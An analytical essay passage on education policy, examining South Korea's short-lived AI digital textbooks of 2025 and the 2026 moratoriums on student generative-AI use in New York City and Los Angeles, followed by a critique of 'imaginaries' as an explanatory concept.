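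Such a trial would be large but possible, with about 78 schools. Detecting an effect of 0.3 standard deviations on teachers' trust, about the size of the caring description's effect, would take 174 teachers in each group if researchers could assign them individually. But teachers in the same school influence each other, so researchers would have to assign whole schools. If a tenth of the variation in trust lies between schools and 20 teachers answer in each, the trial would need 2.9 times as many teachers (1 + 19 × 0.1), or about 26 schools for each purpose.

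Even this trial could not isolate schools from everything else people hear about AI. If the groups reached the same verdict, it might mean that visions have little influence, or that a year of letters from a head teacher is not enough to outweigh the news.

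## What happened when South Korea made AI textbooks official?

In March 2025 South Korean schools began using AI textbooks with the same legal status as printed ones. The National Assembly removed that status in August, after one semester. By then the government had spent more than 1.2 trillion won ($850 million) on the programme, including equipment and teacher training, and publishers had invested about 800 billion won ($567 million), according to Rest of World, a news site that covers technology outside the West. Before lessons began, the ministry and many parents had stated what they wanted from the textbooks, so their criteria can be compared with what people later measured.

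### An AI tutor instead of a cram school

South Korean families spent a record 26 trillion won ($20 billion) on private education in 2022. Many send their children to cram schools (hagwon) to compete for places at leading universities. Lee Ju-ho, the education minister under President Yoon Suk Yeol, hoped AI would reduce the need for this spending. Park and Cho (2023), in *Minister turns to AI classes to cool competition in education*, report that he promised every student an AI tutor, while teachers would concentrate on social and emotional development and active learning. Public schools would then offer what families were buying privately, and children from richer homes would lose their advantage.

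The Ministry of Education's detailed plan, *AI 디지털교과서 추진방안* (2023), or "Plan for Introducing AI Digital Textbooks", came out the same month. It cites Bloom's 1984 essay for the claim that one-to-one teaching works best but cannot be provided for everyone. Each textbook would be a program for one subject that assessed a student's level, recommended what to study next and included an AI tutor. Students, teachers and parents would each have a screen summarising progress. On a sample screen, a third-grader reads that understanding how to borrow in subtraction will raise the share of correct answers from 55 to 80 percent.

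The ministry expected students to become more motivated, think better of themselves and succeed more often. Teachers would use data to plan lessons, and parents would understand their children's difficulties. It also expected lower spending on private tutoring and a narrower gap between rich and poor. The list of expected effects gives no figures, so nobody could say how much improvement would count as success.

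Lee also wanted to change how schools measured success. He predicted that regular checks by the AI tutor would replace written midterm and final exams, and that universities would start to use those checks to assess applicants. If that had happened, much of the evidence about whether the textbooks worked would have come from the textbooks themselves, so a skeptical parent would still have wanted a separate test.

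National ambition was part of the vision too. *The Datafied School in the Neoliberal Era* (Jung, 2024) analyses ministry plans from 2021 and 2023 and a promotional video, and argues that they present education mainly as a way to develop workers for a modernising state. Jung links this to an old fear of falling behind other countries, which recalls the "atoms for development" that Jasanoff and Kim found in Korean nuclear policy.

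### What the label "textbook" required and paid for

Existing rules defined textbooks as printed books, recordings, videos and "electronic works" for students. Officials interpreted this to include older digital textbooks, but the ministry wrote in its plan that their legal position was unclear. It proposed amending a presidential decree to include digital textbooks explicitly. The plan also let schools choose them separately from printed books and replaced one-off development payments with subscriptions.

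To earn the label, a product had to pass one review of its content and another of its technology. Neither review tested how much children learned, so publishers could enter the market without showing that their products improved learning, even though the promise of better learning justified the programme. The ministry planned to study results after the launch, in annual studies and in longer ones lasting three, five and ten years.

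Making AI textbooks official also created a market for them, because the ministry told publishers in October 2023 that every school would have to adopt them. Asia Economy's *AI Textbooks Downgraded to 'Materials'* reports that subscriptions cost 52,500 to 90,500 won a year, with support from the ministry and local education offices. The state's Board of Audit and Inspection later criticised the ministry for telling regional education chiefs, without consulting them first, that they would have to pay. The estimated cost was 336.1 billion won for 2025 and 1.07 trillion won for 2028, according to Asia Economy's *Board of Audit and Inspection*.

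The ministry knew that schools might not use what it provided. Its plan reports that in 2022 only 13.1 percent of students in grades 3 to 6, 15.2 percent in middle school and 8.7 percent in high school had opened the older digital textbooks. The ministry attributed this partly to the textbooks' similarity to printed books. It also warned against repeating the failed optimism about earlier technologies, and thought the remedy was to change the teacher's role.

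### Parents ask for evidence first

In May and June 2024, 56,505 people signed a parents' petition against the textbooks. According to the Friedrich Naumann Foundation's *South Korea slows down on AI education*, the petitioners said constant use of digital devices was already causing problems at home. They demanded scientific studies of children's overall development as well as their learning. Their demand is close to the vision of a protected childhood, and meeting it requires a different kind of evidence than a review of content and technology provides.

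Lee responded that parents would worry less once they understood how schools would use the textbooks. According to *AI textbooks turmoil continues ahead of implementation in South Korea* (Choi, 2024), teachers would supervise, and printed books would remain in use alongside the digital ones until 2028. Those assurances may have addressed the fear that screens would take over, but they did not provide the studies.

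The ministry and the petitioners disagreed less than they appeared to. The ministry had excluded the first two grades because of children's stage of development, and had also left out music, art, physical education and ethics. But it wanted to start with third graders, while the petitioners wanted evidence before any grade used the textbooks.

Another critic, Jungmin Kwon, an education scholar at Seoul National University of Education, argued that the textbooks could strengthen the drill and memorisation Lee hoped to end. In *A Critique of the Artificial Intelligence Digital Textbooks (AIDT) Policy in Korea*, Kwon also asked what would happen to students whose families refused to share their data. Without a student's record, the program has little to adapt to, so these students might get a worse textbook.

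Regional education chiefs asked the ministry to slow down in October 2024. In November the ministry dropped the textbooks planned for Korean and for technology and home economics, and delayed social studies and science until 2027, according to Asia Economy's *AI Digital Textbooks Excluded from Korean Language and Technology & Home Economics*. That month the Korean Teachers and Education Workers Union and several civic groups took legal action against Lee for abuse of authority. They objected to compulsory adoption and to weak protection of children's data.

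In December the union surveyed 2,626 teachers, and 98.5 percent said the training on offer was insufficient. The union already opposed the programme, and its survey may have attracted teachers who agreed, so the true share could be lower. The other large teachers' body, the Korean Federation of Teachers' Associations, welcomed the ministry's plan to spend $760 million over three years on training all teachers, calling it a "balanced approach", according to the World Education Blog's *AI textbooks to arrive in Korea*. The two positions are compatible, because a plan to fund training does not mean that teachers have had it by March.

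### One semester in class

In January 2025, under pressure from the National Assembly, the ministry made adoption voluntary for a year. The textbooks, which covered mathematics, English and computer science, reached schools in March. The Korea Herald reported that, according to the ministry, 33 percent of schools had signed up.

Students, teachers and parents soon complained of factual errors, privacy risks, extra work and more screen time. Ko Ho-dam, a high school student on Jeju Island, told Rest of World that technical problems had delayed every class and that the lessons did not match Ko's level. Lee Hyun-joon, who teaches high school mathematics, found it hard to follow students' progress. The textbooks were supposed to make it easier to match lessons to students' levels and to follow their progress. But Kim Cha-myung, an elementary school teacher near Seoul, said the textbooks saved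 time and helped students who were struggling.

Auditors later checked how much students at the participating schools had used the textbooks between March and May, and surveyed 513 English and mathematics teachers from those schools in July. The table shows the auditors' results beside the adoption figures. The two whole-semester figures come from Kang Kyung-sook, a lawmaker who opposed the programme.

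| Measure | Period in 2025 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Schools that had signed up, ministry figure | Launch in March | 33% |
| Schools that had signed up, Kang's figure | First semester | 37% |
| Students at participating schools who used a textbook on more than 10 days | March to May | 8.1% |
| Students at participating schools who never logged in | March to May | 60% |
| Surveyed teachers who were still using one | July | 14.5% |
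| Schools that had signed up, Kang's figure | Second semester | 19% |

If a third of schools took part and 40 percent of their students logged in at least once, the textbooks reached roughly 13 percent of the students they were meant for, about the same share as the older digital textbooks reached in 2022. The comparison is rough, because the periods differ and schools vary in size, but it doesn't suggest that adding AI solved the problem of low use.

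Among teachers who did not use the textbooks, the most common reason, given by 53 percent, was that they were just digital copies of the printed book and offered no great benefit. These teachers compared the software with the printed book, whereas the ministry had compared it with a private tutor. Choi and Kim's *초등교사의 AI 디지털 교과서 사용의도에 미치는 요인에 관한 연구*, a survey of elementary teachers in and around Seoul, similarly found that the expected benefit to their work predicted their intention to use the textbooks better than ease of use, other people's opinions or available support did.

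### The law of August 2025 and its aftermath

On 4 August 2025 the National Assembly limited the legal definition of a textbook to printed books and e-books. Choi (2025), in *South Korea pulls plug on AI textbooks*, reports that the law excludes "learning support software using intelligent information technology". Schools could still use the products as supplementary material, but a publisher could not regain textbook status for its software by showing that it worked, because the law excludes all software of this type.

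When the AI textbooks lost their official textbook label, they also lost the basis for state funding. Publishers said the government had covered about half of the cost and that subscriptions could rise to nearly 100,000 won. They expected only 2 to 3 percent of schools to continue, but 19 percent did, or 2,095 schools, although some had already secured money for the second semester. The price, the legal status and teachers' experience all changed at about the same time, so the fall from 37 percent does not show how many schools had rejected the software after trying it.

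In December 2025, auditors reported that the ministry had decided to introduce the textbooks after seven internal meetings. It later held 22 forums and other events, but did not ask students, parents or teachers whether or when to introduce the textbooks, or whether to make them compulsory. The auditors also criticised the lack of a pilot. By contrast, the World Bank's *Teachers are leading an AI revolution in Korean classrooms* had described trials of prototypes in selected schools and a "rigorous" evaluation of learning as part of the Korean approach. From 2023, the ministry had about 300 schools try other educational software, but this could not reveal faults in textbooks that publishers had not yet finished.

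In July 2026 a Seoul court dismissed a case two publishers brought against the switch to voluntary adoption, according to Edaily's *'AIDT' 선택 도입 취소소송 1심 각하…발행사들 "항소 검토* (2026). In September Fair Trade Commission investigators accused four companies of rigging bids to supply more than 200,000 tablets for digital textbooks. Park (2026), in *디지털교과서 태블릿 650억 입찰담합 의혹…공정위, 4개사 제재 착수*, values the contracts at about 65 billion won.

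By late November several publishers had eliminated developers' jobs, and a bill to support the industry had stalled. Park (2026), in *AI교육 외치는 정부, 에듀테크는 푸대접*, adds that two education companies had cut research spending by 37 and 66 percent even though their sales and profits rose. The article presents this as a threat to Korea's position against China and Singapore, so the vision of national competitiveness has lasted longer than the textbooks.

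The ministry still wants AI in schools, but it has turned to teaching children about the technology. Teachers had little say over the first programme. The ministry is now supporting them to write materials for 16 AI-related subjects, which will reach classrooms in March 2028, according to the Ministry of Education's *인공지능(AI) 교과, 교원이 주도하여 교육자료부터 인정교과서까지 만든다* (2026).

### Haste, bad software or politics?

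Haste explains much of what went wrong in class. Kang told parliament that printed textbooks take 18 months to develop, nine to review and six to prepare for use, while the AI textbooks got 12, three and three. Kang opposed the AI textbooks, but the auditors found a similar problem. The ministry invited publishers to submit textbooks in August 2023 but didn't supply key technical specifications until December, so the publishers had to redesign their systems. Even Kim Cha-myung, who liked the textbooks, thinks they failed because everyone rushed.

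More time might have produced better software and better-trained teachers. But the parents' petition came nine months before the launch, so faults in the finished product cannot have caused it. Parents who objected to more screen time would also have objected to a program that worked perfectly. Lim, Choi and Lee (2026), in *Weavers*, blame limited functions, a poor fit with teaching and teachers' lack of influence. A longer schedule would have given teachers more influence only if the ministry had used the time to consult them.

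Yoon's removal from office affected the outcome more than opposition to the textbooks did. He declared martial law in December 2024, was impeached that month and lost office in April 2025. The petition, the education chiefs' request and the first cuts to the programme all came earlier. The Assembly had already passed a similar law, but the acting president vetoed it. After Lee Jae-myung, who had promised to reverse the policy, won the presidential election in June, the Democratic Party could pass the law without fear of a veto. If Yoon had stayed in office, the textbooks might have survived as an unpopular option.

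Party loyalty may have influenced schools as well. The Friedrich Naumann Foundation reports that 98 percent of schools in conservative Daegu used the textbooks in at least one subject, compared with 8 percent in more liberal Sejong, 9 percent in South Jeolla and 12 percent in Gwangju. The foundation is close to a German liberal party and does not say where it got these figures, so they need confirmation. If they are right, politics could explain the gap, but so could a regional education office urging its schools to sign up.

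Politics and visions of education are hard to separate here. The two parties may have disagreed because they wanted different things from schools, or their supporters may have adopted their party's view. A survey asking parents in Daegu and Sejong what evidence would change their minds could help distinguish these explanations, because parents divided only by party loyalty might ask for the same evidence and still reach opposite conclusions.

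### Was one semester a fair test?

Publishers argue that politicians condemned the textbooks before anyone had tested them. Hwang Geun-sik, chair of the committee representing the companies, asked whether it was right to conclude that they had "no effect" without measuring it. Publishers also say the textbooks could help children in rural areas, children with disabilities and those who speak little Korean. In their view, without public funding only families who can pay would have such software, which would widen the gap the programme was supposed to narrow.

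Their best evidence is a survey by the Korea Textbook Association and publishers, who had a lot of money at stake. Choi (2025), in *75% of Teachers Who Used AIDT "Helpful for Classes*, reports that more than 75 percent of teachers who actively used the textbooks found them useful. Only 37.6 percent of these teachers worried about literacy, compared with 71.5 percent of those who did not use them. Using the textbooks may have reassured them, but teachers who dislike a product also tend to stop using it, and the audit found that only about one in seven had continued.

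The publishers are right that a semester was too short to judge most of the ministry's promises. Families were unlikely to end years of private tutoring after four months, and a study of children's overall development would take much longer. But a semester was long enough to find out whether the software worked reliably and whether teachers wanted it.

More time alone would not have made the test fair. Suppose the textbooks raised scores by 0.2 standard deviations among the 8.1 percent of students who used them on more than ten days, and did nothing for the rest. The average gain across all students would be about 0.016 standard deviations, too small for most studies to detect. Schools had also volunteered to use the textbooks, so they may have differed from other schools from the start. During the voluntary year, the ministry could have randomly chosen which interested schools got the textbooks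 first, trained their teachers beforehand, and compared their students with those at schools still waiting.

A second attempt would depend on people who lost confidence in the government during the first. Publishers say they invested because they trusted the government. Kim Cha-myung, who would probably have volunteered for a slower trial, told Rest of World, "We no longer trust the government".

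## Why did New York City and Los Angeles halt student use of generative AI?

On 2 September 2026 the two largest school districts in the United States stopped most of their students from using generative AI at school. New York City banned it for a year up to eighth grade, while Los Angeles blocked it on district devices for students of every age. New York's decision followed months of campaigning by parents and teachers, many of whom did not trust the school system to protect children. Officials there also adopted a new standard that requires a tool's supporters to show that it helps. Los Angeles gave far fewer reasons, and the news surprised even members of its school board.

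### From the first bans to "Ed"

Both districts had banned generative AI before. Los Angeles blocked ChatGPT in December 2022, soon after its release, and New York did the same in January 2023. Mills Rodrigo (2026) recounts how quickly they changed course in *America's Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums*. By May 2023 David Banks, then New York's schools chancellor, was ready to "embrace" the chatbot's potential, and in August Alberto Carvalho, the Los Angeles superintendent, was looking into a more permissive policy. Neither man could yet know much about how chatbots affected learning. The Turkish trial that found worse exam results, for example, took place only that autumn.

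Los Angeles then commissioned its own AI platform, called Ed. Students tried it at a public launch in March 2024, and the district promised that it would "revolutionize" how schools meet individual needs, according to Blume (2026) in *LAUSD Adopts Moratorium on Student AI Use*. LA School Report describes Ed as a chatbot meant to be each student's "personal assistant" and adds that the district shut it down within three months. AllHere, the start-up that built Ed, had furloughed most of its staff.

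The district didn't run Ed long enough to show whether children can learn from such an assistant, but Ed's collapse does raise doubts about how the district chose software. LAist's *California's two biggest school districts botched AI deals* lists techno-optimism, staff shortages and a fear of missing out among the pressures on schools to adopt AI, and suggests that buyers could avoid much regret by demanding answers in plain English. Aguilar, a University of Southern California researcher quoted in Piedmont Exedra's *California schools debate how much AI belongs in classrooms* (2026), wants schools to decide beforehand how many and what kinds of mistakes they will accept. Aguilar says schools too often discuss this only after something has gone wrong.

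### New York's traffic lights

In March 2026 New York published draft guidance that sorted uses of AI by risk. Teachers had a green light to brainstorm lesson plans and draft routine messages, and a yellow light to adapt materials for students with disabilities if a trained professional checked the results. Grading, discipline, counselling and student placement decisions got a red light. In the official announcement (New York City Public Schools, 2026), the new chancellor, Kamar Samuels, called AI a "powerful tool" that would give teachers more time for their students. This was the vision of relief for teachers. The guidance put students' own use under yellow but added little about it.

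The sentence "The question is not whether AI belongs in schools" particularly angered critics of the guidance. Remapping Debate's *But our deal with the devil will be a good one* (2026) replied that this was precisely the question, and that officials had presented fatalism as realism. The guidance took AI's place in schools for granted and set out ten steps for approving products.

Tim Requarth, a science writer whose son attends a city school, thought officials had chosen the wrong problem. In The Third Hemisphere's *Schools Don't Need an AI Plan. They Need a Teacher Support Plan*, Requarth calls the guidance "a procurement document". Students can already produce an essay in ten seconds on their phones, so careful vetting of classroom software does not help an English teacher who can no longer tell from take-home essays which students have learned to write. Requarth proposes that the city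 match every dollar it spends on buying AI with a dollar to help teachers redesign their lessons.

Requarth had not known that his son used an AI reading tutor until the boy mentioned "Amira" over dinner. Other parents had similar experiences. City Council member Lincoln Restler received dozens of complaints about children talking to AI programs to learn to read.

### How the campaign changed the policy

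Opponents had begun organising the previous autumn. Haimson's petition, *Please enact a two-year moratorium on the use of generative AI*, cited threats to privacy, critical thinking, creativity and the environment. It had about 1,500 signatures in March and more than 3,000 by late May. The AI Moratorium Coalition (AIM) brought together parents, privacy advocates and teachers, including members of MORE-UFT, a caucus within the city's teachers' union that urged people to resist "the narrative of inevitability". The union's president, Michael Mulgrew, had contributed a friendly statement to the March announcement, so some of his members were calling for a moratorium before he was.

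*Mamdani allies urge him to issue moratorium on AI in schools* (Touré, 2026), a report from an April rally, describes many of the campaigners as allies of the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani. Later that month the city put plans for an AI-focused high school on hold after parents protested, according to The Star's *AI high school is put on hold after parental backlash* (2026). When the consultation closed on 8 May, officials had received more than 6,000 comments, 48 percent from educators and 42 percent from parents.

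At the end of May, Samuels admitted that the draft had "missed the mark". Chalkbeat's *NYC Chancellor Kamar Samuels pledges stronger AI guardrails* (2026) reports that Samuels had started from the position that AI was here and schools had to work out how to use it. The chancellor had expected parents to be afraid of the technology but came to think they were mostly angry, and that they lacked trust in institutions, data security and technology companies. Officials who think parents are afraid of a new tool will explain it to them, but explanations from people parents don't trust may only make them angrier.

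GovTech's *New York City Council Asks Schools to Pause AI Adoption* (2026) reports that 29 of the 51 City Council members asked for a pause in June, objecting that the guidance had not done enough to involve parents and teachers or deal with data privacy. In July, Samuels asked schools to stop buying software until the final rules were ready, according to Chalkbeat's *Kamar Samuels asks NYC schools to pause software purchases* (2026).

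The official vision therefore changed only after the distrust had become obvious. In March the same chancellor had been promoting AI.

### What New York changed in September

| | March 2026 draft | September 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|
| Students up to eighth grade | Yellow light, largely left to teachers' judgement | No student-facing generative AI for a year |
| High school students | Yellow light, largely left to teachers' judgement | AI lessons, supervised use in career courses, five pilots |
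| Teachers' planning and routine tasks | Allowed | Allowed |
| Grading and decisions about students | Prohibited | Prohibited |
| Software review | Privacy and security, with bias and effectiveness to follow in June | Privacy and security, with bias and effectiveness still to follow |

The ban covers nearly 600,000 children, about two-thirds of the city's students, from classes for two-year-olds up. The city also prohibited companion chatbots in every grade. The rules for teachers hardly changed; the ban on AI grading, for instance, had been in place since March.

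Students with disabilities can keep using any assistive technology listed in their individual support plans. City officials gave the example of a student with severe cerebral palsy who types with eye-tracking software and would not have to stop when classmates reached their screen-time limit. Students learning English can still use necessary tools, such as an approved translation app. Students in career courses can use AI if the work requires it and a teacher supervises.

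High schools may also apply to join one of five pilots. The city capped these at 50,000 students in total and five classes per school, and each student can take part in only one. The limits below come from *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First* (NYC Mayor's Office, 2026) and New York City Public Schools' published policy.

| Pilot | What students do | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Quill | Read closely and support claims with evidence | 15 minutes a week |
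| Edia | Explain their reasoning in mathematics, with step-by-step coaching | 20 minutes a week, never for homework |
| Brisk Teaching | Practise with texts or videos the teacher has chosen | 10 to 20 minutes, once or twice a week |
| Playlab | Use AI applications made for an assignment and check their output for bias | 45 minutes a week, two assignments a term |
| Intel AI-Ready Schools | Develop AI solutions to local problems | One class period a week |

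The city also announced that it would remove more than 38 programs from schools or disable their AI features. Amira and products from the large publisher HMH would lose their AI features, and schools would have to stop using any product whose maker could not switch off the AI. Eight days before term, officials had not named all the programs or explained how they would enforce the rules, according to Chalkbeat's *What to know about NYC's new AI ban and screen time limits* (2026). They had also admitted that they had little hard data on how much AI schools were using.

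### Who has to prove what

Mamdani explained the reasoning at a press conference (NYC Mayor's Office, *Mayor Mamdani Holds Press Conference To Make Education Announcement With Chancellor Samuels*, 2026). "Just because technology is everywhere doesn't mean that it belongs everywhere," he said. He said the technology industry wanted people to think AI in early education was inevitable and necessary, and that the city disagreed. This reopened the question of whether AI belonged in schools, which the March guidance had closed.

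The new position moved the burden of proof. Schools that assume AI belongs in the classroom can keep an AI reading tutor for six-year-olds until someone shows that it does harm, but schools that assume children should learn from people need good independent evidence that it helps. The city could therefore reverse its decision about a program like Amira without learning anything new about how well it taught reading.

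Campaigners had asked for this change in March. Kelly Clancy, founder of Parents for AI Caution, told Amsterdam News (2026) that the city should have to show why AI was better for her children than "a human-centered, traditional classroom". That is much harder to show than that AI is better than no help at all.

Mamdani said he had yet to see a study showing that AI benefits elementary or middle school students, apart from research paid for by companies that stood to profit. The strongest trials of student-facing generative AI partly support him. The Sierra Leone trial found a gain among junior secondary students, but Google helped to run it. Still, dismissing every company-funded study would exclude those with independent testing, such as this one. A lack of favourable studies is a good reason not to buy a product, but it does not show that the product does harm.

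The city has made its own standard hard to meet. None of its pilots involves children below ninth grade, so they will provide no direct evidence about whether a well-designed tool could help a ten-year-old. Companies can pay for trials elsewhere, but the mayor would discount the results. Unless independent researchers run studies in other districts, New York could still lack evidence next summer and extend the ban for that reason.

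Samuels offered a second standard, productive struggle. "That struggle isn't a flaw in the system — it is learning," the chancellor said, adding that no app, chatbot or algorithm could replicate it for a child. Taken literally, this is a reason to refuse AI whatever the trials show. But the city's written policy praises the high school pilots for tasks that "engage students in productive struggle". Officials evidently think well-designed software can leave room for struggle, at least for teenagers.

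The city also compares the tools with worksheets in high school, but with human teaching in seventh grade. According to the policy, while a high school teacher works with one small group, the pilots can give other students support that "a worksheet cannot provide". Seventh-grade teachers who work with small groups also have other students who need support. Edia might well fail with 12-year-olds, but the policy offers no evidence that it would.

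Mamdani justified the age limit by comparing AI to cooking. A six-year-old is too young to slice an onion or use a stove safely, but a 16-year-old can learn. The comparison makes sense if the danger depends on maturity. But if the danger is that students will skip work they need to do, it depends more on what they already know. A 15-year-old who cannot yet build an argument may then need as much protection as a younger child.

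The mayor again presented AI as inevitable when discussing high school, arguing that teenagers were growing up in an "AI-saturated world" whether adults liked it or not, and that it would be irresponsible not to prepare them. The policy thus follows a vision of protected childhood up to eighth grade and one of preparation for work after that. The second vision is tested less strictly, as nobody at the press conference asked supporters of AI lessons or career courses to prove that these help students find better jobs.

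### What the city checks, and what it has promised to check

New York City reviews software through its Enterprise Request Management Application (ERMA) process. State law requires companies to explain what student data they collect and how they protect it, and the city checks this through ERMA. In March, officials expected to add reviews of algorithmic bias and instructional effectiveness by June. In the September policy, the city is still "committed to building" its capacity in both areas.

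Mamdani told reporters that new technology would have to meet rigorous criteria covering privacy, efficacy and benefits to students. The press release similarly promises a review of evidence on learning, ethics and earlier research. The September policy has already changed which tools children may use, but for now a program can still pass ERMA without any proof that students learn from it, much as it could under European or British rules.

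The choice of pilots reflects the same limits. Officials looked for tools that had passed ERMA and left the thinking to the student. The second criterion fits the city's vision well, but officials can apply it by reading a product description, without measuring whether students can write better or solve harder problems afterwards.

The mayor said the pilots would have defined learning goals, and the city is developing a "limited evaluation plan". A good plan would have to account for how little time students may spend using the tools. A student who used Quill for 15 minutes a week from September to the end of March would spend about seven hours on it, so any gain would probably be modest. With up to 50,000 places, the city has enough students to detect one. If more schools apply than the city can accept, choosing them by lottery would also provide a comparison group, which South Korea did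 not do in its voluntary year.

### A surprise in Los Angeles

Los Angeles announced its ban a few hours after New York, at the first meeting of a committee the school board had set up to recommend a policy on generative AI. Parents from the group Schools Beyond Screens had come to demand a moratorium and had to rewrite their speeches at the podium. One of them, Bridie Lee, told the committee that "perhaps our work here is done", Education Week reported.

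The Los Angeles ban covers every grade, an estimated 378,000 students in total, and is stricter for teenagers than New York's because it has no high school pilots. Before the ban, students aged 13 and over could use approved tools under supervision after a lesson on digital citizenship. Dale (2026), in *LAUSD students barred from AI use*, reports that filtering software now blocks AI sites and apps on district laptops and tablets. The filter also works when students sign in to a district account on a personal device, but they can sign out and use a chatbot for homework.

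Los Angeles officials gave only brief reasons. Pia Sadaqatmal, the chief academic officer, called AI an emerging technology and said the district wanted to keep teaching and learning at the centre of its decision. A spokesperson told K-12 Dive that the restrictions would last while the district reviewed safeguards and how teachers use AI in lessons. These statements are as consistent with ordinary caution as with a vision of protected childhood. Los Angeles had several reasons to stop, including parents' campaigning over screens, New York's announcement that morning and the district's experience with Ed, and officials did not say which mattered most.

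The district has been clearer about screen time, which the board voted in June to restrict. The filtering software can record how long students use each app "to the second", and officials plan to share the figures with parents. Sparks reports that experts increasingly care more about the quality of screen use than the amount, and that there is little research on screens in classrooms.

### Too little or too much?

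AIM called New York's policy a "step in the right direction" but still wants a two-year pause for everyone. Its members object to the pilots, the loose limits on staff and the lack of metrics for evaluating tools. Martina Meijer, a fourth-grade teacher in the union caucus, told Mills Rodrigo that high school students are "extremely vulnerable" because teenagers may turn to chatbots for emotional support. The ban on companion chatbots addresses part of this concern at school, but neither it nor a ban on all AI in high school could stop students from using chatbots on their phones at home.

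The complaint about metrics is stronger. If the city publishes its metrics only after seeing the results, campaigners will have reason to suspect that officials picked the ones that made the pilots look good. When asked why the pause would last one year instead of two, Mamdani said the city could extend or amend it depending on the results, but he did not say what results would lead to either.

Others fear that students will lose useful help or preparation. Julie Samuels, who leads the industry group Tech:NYC, wants high school students to have more than an hour a week with career-readiness tools. Her members have an interest in that, but the policy does guarantee little preparation. Outside the pilots and career courses, high school students get two 45-minute lessons about AI a year. Hidalgo (2026), in *NYC's DOE AI Ban?*, points out that the announcement describes no AI lessons for younger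 children, although a council member quoted in the city's press release welcomed such lessons.

Experts and students in Los Angeles had mixed reactions to the ban, according to LAist's *Should LAUSD restrict generative AI?* (2026). One likely drawback is unequal access. A 16-year-old with a laptop and a paid chatbot subscription at home can keep practising, while a classmate with only a district Chromebook cannot. The ban may protect both students' classwork but leave only one of them prepared to use AI well.

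Educators disagree about what the tools contributed. Dan Weisberg, a former first deputy chancellor in New York, argues that AI can help teachers find students who have fallen far behind and plan lessons for them. Shael Polakow-Suransky, another former deputy chancellor, described a Bronx class where students used an AI tutor to convert fractions to decimals. Many eventually got the right answers, but few showed that they understood the concept, and the teacher was too busy fixing technical problems to help. This was a single lesson, so it is weak evidence about AI tutors in general.

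Meg Leta Jones, a Georgetown University professor who studies technology and families, supports switching off the most problematic features but would rather leave the decision to schools and communities than to a huge district. Clancy sees an advantage in size because restrictions can push companies to remove such features, according to Education Week. Companies that would ignore a single school may well redesign a product for a customer as large as New York.

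The bans have also encouraged campaigners elsewhere. Axios' *AI backlash comes to the classroom* (2026) reported that candidates for Chicago's school board were signing a pledge in September to seek a three-year moratorium. Some education technology experts worry that other districts will copy the two largest without examining their own needs.

Both districts must decide what to do next by the summer of 2027. The Los Angeles committee has meetings planned from 9 December to 7 April and is due to make recommendations to the board by the end of the school year. Its chair, Kelly Gonez, broadly agrees with the ban but does not expect "a pause for forever". In New York, a new Technology in Schools Coalition of students, parents, educators, union partners, campaigners and elected officials will report in April 2027. Julie Samuels of Tech:NYC, who has already asked for wider access, will be a member,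 so the coalition will have to agree with her on what counts as success.

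## Do shared visions explain these judgements, or only describe them?

Los Angeles blocked generative AI for students of every age and gave few reasons. If a researcher explained the ban by a vision of protected childhood, the main evidence for that vision would be the ban itself. Critics of the concept of imaginaries object to this circularity. They also say that researchers rely too much on official documents, apply the term too loosely, and have visions of their own. Even if these objections can be answered, something simpler than a shared vision might explain why people trust or distrust AI in schools.

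### Is the argument circular?

Mamlok treats schools' and universities' first reactions to ChatGPT as evidence of imaginaries, and attributes the differences between those reactions to different imaginaries, values and goals. But Mamlok has no separate evidence of what the officials who banned the chatbot imagined. New York dropped its first ban within months. If one imaginary produced the ban and another the reversal, imaginaries can change as quickly as policies, although Jasanoff describes them as durable. If the same imaginary produced both, it does not explain why officials changed their minds. A simpler explanation is that they panicked about cheating and then took a closer look.

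To avoid circular reasoning, researchers must identify the vision from one set of evidence and the judgement from another. Few studies are designed to do this. *Capturing the invisible* (Rudek, 2021) reviewed 43 papers on energy imaginaries and found that only seven had a clear plan of analysis. Those seven showed what each imaginary consisted of and how its parts fitted together, while most of the others just listed imaginaries. Rudek repeats a warning from Sergio Sismondo, who edited a journal issue on the subject, that the concept is useful only if it is stable enough to show how a vision could influence people's choices.

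Researchers could check this with a blind test. They could collect the AI strategies that 40 school districts published in 2025, remove the districts' names, and give the strategies to readers who do not know what the districts did in 2026. The readers would predict what evidence each district later demanded from suppliers. If they did no better than people who knew only each district's size and budget, the visions in the strategies would not help explain those demands.

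Jasanoff defends the concept by saying it was never meant to name a simple cause. It grew out of her earlier idea of co-production, which *States of Knowledge* (Jasanoff, 2004) defines as the proposition that the ways people know and represent the world are inseparable from the ways they choose to live in it. For example, a society that values individual achievement tests schoolchildren one by one, and universities and employers use their individual scores to select people. Learning then seems to be something each child has a certain amount of, which makes individual tests look natural. Neither the value nor the measurement is the sole cause of the other.

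Jasanoff calls co-production an "idiom", a way of interpreting events, and denies that it is a theory with predictive power. She writes that it "begs for illustration rather than proof". Jasanoff and Simmet (2021), in *Renewing the Future*, accordingly criticise energy researchers who treat imaginaries as independent variables, ready-made external causes that determine whether a country adopts solar power. They argue that imaginaries are, if anything, "dependent", because people assemble them from memories, images, habits and existing technology.

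This defence protects the concept but weakens the claim about trust, because an interpretation that needs only illustration cannot establish that visions change people's judgements. Researchers sometimes make stronger claims. The Harvard Program on Science, Technology and Society says that imaginaries help explain why some visions win support over others. Hendriks and colleagues write that shared visions shape politics, but end by recommending that researchers treat imaginaries as "descriptive tools".

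Co-production can still be tested. A cold room makes a thermostat turn on the heating, which then warms the room, so influence runs both ways, but a clock and a thermometer can track each step. In New York, parents' distrust came before the chancellor's change of vision, and the new burden of proof came after it. This order is consistent with influence in both directions but does not prove it, since officials under pressure may have decided on a ban first and found a vision to justify it afterwards. *Between temporalities, imaginaries and imagination* cites Mische's warning that trying to pinpoint the real effects of particular imagined futures can be misleading, which is a good reason to test one step at a time.

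### Whose vision is it?

Of the 43 papers Rudek reviewed, 22 used documents from governments or other major players in the energy system, and 13 used media coverage. Only two used observations of everyday life. Interviews were the most common method, but many of the people interviewed were politicians, experts or industry representatives. Researchers who rely on such sources can easily mistake what a ministry hopes for with what the country as a whole hopes for.

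Rudek describes a study by Smith and Tidwell that shows what documents can miss. Smith and Tidwell talked to people in the coal and uranium regions of Wyoming and Colorado, and found that these energy workers imagined the future of energy differently from the dominant national vision, which reflected the position of consumers. Researchers doing the same in education would ask teaching assistants and the parents of struggling readers what they want from AI, as well as read the ministry's strategy.

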